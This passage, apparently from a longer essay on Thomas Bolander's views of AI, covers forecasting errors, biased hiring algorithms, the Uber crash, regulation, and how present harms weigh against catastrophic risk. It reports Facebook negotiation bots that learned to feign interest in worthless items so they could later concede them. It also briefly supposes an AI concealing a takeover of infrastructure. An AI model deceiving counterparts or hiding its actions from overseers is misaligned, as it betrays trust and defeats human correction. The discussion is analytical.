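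Recent forecasters have mostly made the opposite mistake, underestimating progress. In *AI Forecasting: One Year In*, Steinhardt (2022) checked predictions that professional forecasters made in August 2021 about AI test scores in June 2022. On MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected a best score of about 13%, but the actual best was 50%. They also underestimated scores on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, and slightly overestimated them on a test of recognizing images deliberately altered to fool AI. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 tournament that included superforecasters, people with an outstanding record at predicting many kinds of events. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts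 gave it about 9%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

These results partly support Bolander's distrust of forecasts, since even people with outstanding records were badly off. But the misses were mostly in one direction, so a listener could have adjusted for them. Short-range forecasts also have an advantage over the ones Armstrong and Sotala collected, because a researcher who predicts next year's test scores soon finds out how good the prediction was and can do better the next time. So someone can reasonably refuse to name a year for human-level AI and still say something useful about the next year or two.

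Experts' longer timelines have also become shorter. Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers' combined answers gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without disruption. A year earlier, the date for a 50% chance had been 2060. AI has progressed for three years since the 2023 survey, and a new one would probably produce earlier dates.

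The survey also gives a reason not to take 2047 too seriously. Some of the researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, and their 50% date for when machines could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet changing the wording moved the date by 69 years.

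Bolander gave no date for "far in the future", so nobody can score his forecast as Steinhardt scored the test predictions. The year 2047, thirty years after his talk, arguably counts as far. But the speed of progress over the past few years makes his forecast look too slow, and his expectation that commercial AI would long remain specialised has already proved wrong. His 2019 reason for holding back has held up better, provided that people don't take it as reassurance. A careful listener would have learned from the examples of Turing and Simon to expect delays, and would have been wrong about the MATH scores of 2022 and the Olympiad of 2025.

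## How he weighs catastrophic risk against present harms

Bolander is not known to have commented on the pause letter or the extinction statement. In his talks, he mostly describes dangers that had already caused trouble or that researchers had demonstrated. He opened his September 2017 and November 2019 talks with the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2017*, which singled out AI and robotics as especially in need of better governance, but his own examples were smaller and more concrete.

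### Errors learned from data

In an appendix to the 2017 talk, Bolander wrote that big-data algorithms are never cleverer than their data, and often stupider. He gave the example of hiring, where an algorithm trained on a company's past applications and appointments will "necessarily" learn any bias in them and often amplify it. Suppose a company has hired men slightly more often than equally qualified women. A program trained to predict whom the company would hire will learn that small difference, and if it always shortlists the likelier candidate, it will always pick the man over an equally qualified woman.

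A year later Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Still, "necessarily" is too strong. Engineers can often reduce a bias by adjusting the data or checking the results for each group, though they have to look for it first.

On his next slide, Bolander gave a reason to use such algorithms anyway. People were posting 300 million pictures a day on Facebook, and he estimated that checking them by hand would take 10,000 people working full time, who would find the job extremely tiring. Each person would have to check 30,000 pictures a day, or about one a second for eight hours. Without a flawed algorithm, the pictures would be checked by tired people who also make mistakes, or not checked at all.

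Errors still harm the users they affect. Bolander showed his 2019 audience an Easter cake that Instagram had mistaken for nudity, and a notice that Instagram had disabled a user's whole account for breaking its rules and would not be able to reactivate it. Losing an account can be serious for someone who sells cakes through it, while losing one picture of a cake is trivial.

Altered stop signs are a different problem because somebody causes the error on purpose. Under the heading "This is not a stop sign", Bolander cited a 2017 paper by Evtimov and colleagues, which found that a few stickers could make a neural network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A human driver would have seen a stop sign with stickers on it. Training the network on more photographs of ordinary signs won't necessarily fix this, since an attacker can design stickers to exploit whatever the network has learned.

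### The Uber crash

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Bolander presented the crash in November 2019 using a passage from a Wired article. The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and was travelling at 43.5 miles an hour (70 km/h) when it struck her. At that speed a car covers almost 110 metres in 5.6 seconds, roughly twice the distance it needs to stop on a dry road. But the software kept changing its classification of her, first between vehicle and "other", then between "other" and bicycle.

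The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found that each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the car's path. The software's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

On the slide before this one, which also shows Tesla accidents from 2016 and 2019, Bolander listed three problems with neural networks. They may lack training data for an unfamiliar object, they have a weaker grasp of context than people do, and they integrate perception with decisions less closely. Herzberg's death fits the third especially well, because a driver who sees something large moving in the dark will usually brake before working out what it is.

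Neural networks were only part of the cause, though. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had programmed the software to wait a second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false. The safety driver was looking at a phone. Bolander's 2017 slides include an earlier Uber crash in Tempe, from March that year, in which the other driver had failed to give way. According to the caption, Uber was postponing its experiments indefinitely, but it resumed testing within days.

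Driverless cars have become much safer since then. In Waymo's own comparisons, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. But unusual situations have still caused trouble. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from another company, Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, and then pulled over to the side of the road with her underneath it. That looks like the weak grasp of context on Bolander's list, but Waymo's record suggests that driverless cars need not be more dangerous than human drivers.

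### The chatbots that stopped writing English

The 2017 appendix also describes an episode where the public alarm was much greater than the harm. Facebook researchers had trained chatbots to bargain over a few books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own point value for each item, and the two had to agree on who got what. The bots first learned from negotiations between people and then practised against each other, with a reward for the points they won.

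One of Bolander's slides is titled "Balls have zero to me to me to me", with several more repetitions, a line from such a conversation. Below it he quoted the researchers' explanation that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". When both bots kept learning from each other, they drifted away from English because the reward depended on the deal and not on the grammar. To prevent this, the researchers kept one bot fixed while the other learned.

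He then put coverage from Politiken (31 July 2017) and the New York Post (1 August 2017) next to the quotation, with no comment on the slide. Many news outlets reported that week that Facebook had shut down bots that had invented a secret language.

Bolander's slides don't mention another result in the paper, which deserved more attention than the garbled English. Without being programmed to deceive, some bots learned to feign interest in an item worth nothing to them so that they could later "concede" it in exchange for something valuable. This was harmless with hats and balls, but people who worry about more capable systems worry about this kind of unplanned strategy.

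### Companies, speed and regulation

By March 2024 Bolander was concerned about AI companies as well as the faults in their systems. He told DTU that without the money OpenAI, Google and others had invested, AI would probably be less advanced and people might not have discovered its potential. But he asked whether such companies wanted to develop AI for the common good, or whether money would decide what they did when they had to compromise on morality. He thought there might therefore be reason to worry that AI was developing too fast for society to adapt.

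The pause letter's signers had also complained about speed. In the interview, Bolander responded by calling for both regulation and more development. He wanted society to place quite high demands on itself when regulating AI, because the technology is so complicated and we "don't necessarily know what we're dealing with". If a model acts in a racist or sexist way, he said, "we must pull it back and reassess it". He called such faults teething problems and thought it imperative to push ahead with new technology that would remove them.

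He also acknowledged that technology sometimes does damage before anyone notices the problem. TechDK Kommissionen, a commission he sat on, had warned in its second report that much harm may already have happened by the time lawmakers regulate a new technology. Its members wanted to set limits anyway, before the development "løber fra os" (runs away from us). The wording is the commission's and not necessarily his, but it closely resembles what he said.

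Bolander has worked on these questions with both business and government. DTU's *Appointments* lists a seat on a council under Dansk Erhverv, the Danish chamber of commerce, in 2021–2022, just before he joined the government's expert group on tech giants. A member of parliament later asked how the government would follow up the group's 2024 report on AI. In its cautious reply, Folketinget's *Besvarelse af spørgsmål 118 alm. del* (2024), the government says it wants Denmark to benefit from AI in welfare, the green transition and the labour market, and agrees that some "hegnspæle" (fence posts) are needed around the tech giants.

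### The car without mirrors

Bolander explained to DTU how regulation and invention fit together by imagining that the first cars had no side or rear-view mirrors. Drivers would have had many accidents when they reversed or changed lanes. Society could have banned reversing and lane changes, or somebody could have invented mirrors. With AI, he said, "we will probably have to do both".

The comparison works for a fault like bias. People notice the problem, the company withdraws the model, engineers improve it, and later users are better off. Herzberg's death is a harder case because it could not be undone, but the investigation could still make other pedestrians safer. People can learn from accidents if they can see them happening, if each is small compared with society, and if the survivors can change the design. An AI takeover of critical infrastructure would not meet the last two conditions,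 and might not meet the first if the AI concealed what it was doing.

The analogy can still be partly adapted to that case, since society could forbid reversing until somebody had invented the mirror. Regulators treat new medicines in roughly this way, requiring a company to show that a drug is acceptably safe before selling it. But Bolander did not take the analogy in this direction, and his imaginary drivers have their accidents first, so it should not be read as support for a pause.

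Regulators can forbid a dangerous manoeuvre only if they know which one it is. With cars, a few minor collisions would have shown them. But if nobody knows what an AI system is capable of, as Bolander told DTU, a ban written in advance may cover the wrong thing or have to be very broad.

### Whether the two concerns compete

In the interview, Bolander did not rank faults like bias against the risk of extinction. Others did so as soon as the two warnings appeared. *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI* (2023), a reply to the pause letter, recommends prioritizing AI's actual impact over alarm about theoretical risks from superintelligence, and calls for more governance and for funding of transparent research. On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from the history of technology that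 the people who control a technology are the greatest source of risk. Bolander comes close to this argument when he asks whether companies will serve the common good.

A good reason to put present harms first is that people are already suffering them. Another is that researchers can check whether a remedy works. If a bank changes its lending model, they can count how many people it wrongly refuses before and after. When no catastrophe has happened, nobody can count how many a safety measure prevented, so money spent on such measures could be wasted for years without anyone finding out.

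When the extinction statement came out, Dan Hendrycks gave the usual reply that society can address both present harms and catastrophic risks. Many measures serve both purposes. Outside testing before release can reveal whether a model is biased and whether it helps attackers break into a power grid. Incident reports and legal liability also help with both.

The people who signed the warnings were also closer to the critics than the headlines suggested. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) surveyed early signers of the pause letter about their motives. Wired noted that relatively few feared a looming threat to humanity. This was a student paper with a small sample, but it is a good reason not to infer anyone's view of extinction from a signature.

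Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about distraction in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They showed 10,800 people headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more whichever headlines they read. This is fairly strong evidence about the public, but it doesn't settle what happens in a ministry with six officials working on AI or a research council with a fixed budget, where time or money spent on one problem can't be spent on the other.

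### From "distant" to "not urgent"

How much to spend on catastrophic risk depends partly on how soon it might arise, and by autumn 2026 the disagreement about this was extreme. In *Derfor frygter de, der bygger AI, for menneskehedens fremtid*, Andersson (2026) cites a leading safety researcher at a large AI company who put the risk that AI wipes out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, are more pessimistic. In *The Problem* (2024), they argue that smarter-than-human AI will bring an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops it this decade, and they would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

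In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport (2026) responded to Anthropic employees who had said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, that many key innovations are missing, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. But his confidence about the missing innovations is also a forecast, and experts have often predicted advances in AI both too early and too late.

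Even if Newport is right that human-level AI is far off, it doesn't follow that work on preventing catastrophe can wait. If human-level AI is 20 years away and reliable safeguards take 15 years to develop, work has to start within five years. A system might also do enormous damage without matching people at everything, for instance if it were very good at breaking into computer networks but mediocre at the rest. Bolander called human-like intelligence distant in his 2017 talk, but he did not conclude in that talk, the 2019 talk or the 2024 interview that catastrophe was therefore not urgent.

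Current AI systems may be too limited to cause a catastrophe, which would keep the risk down for now. But that protection weakens every time a company releases a more capable model, and companies are trying to do that as fast as they can. If nobody knows the technology's limits, the people responsible might not notice when the protection is gone.

Starting early has a drawback, because it is hard to design safeguards for a machine that nobody can describe. An engineer who tried to make human-level AI safe in 1990 would have had no language models to test and would probably have prepared for the wrong kind of system. Engineers in 2026 have models to work on and known weaknesses to fix.
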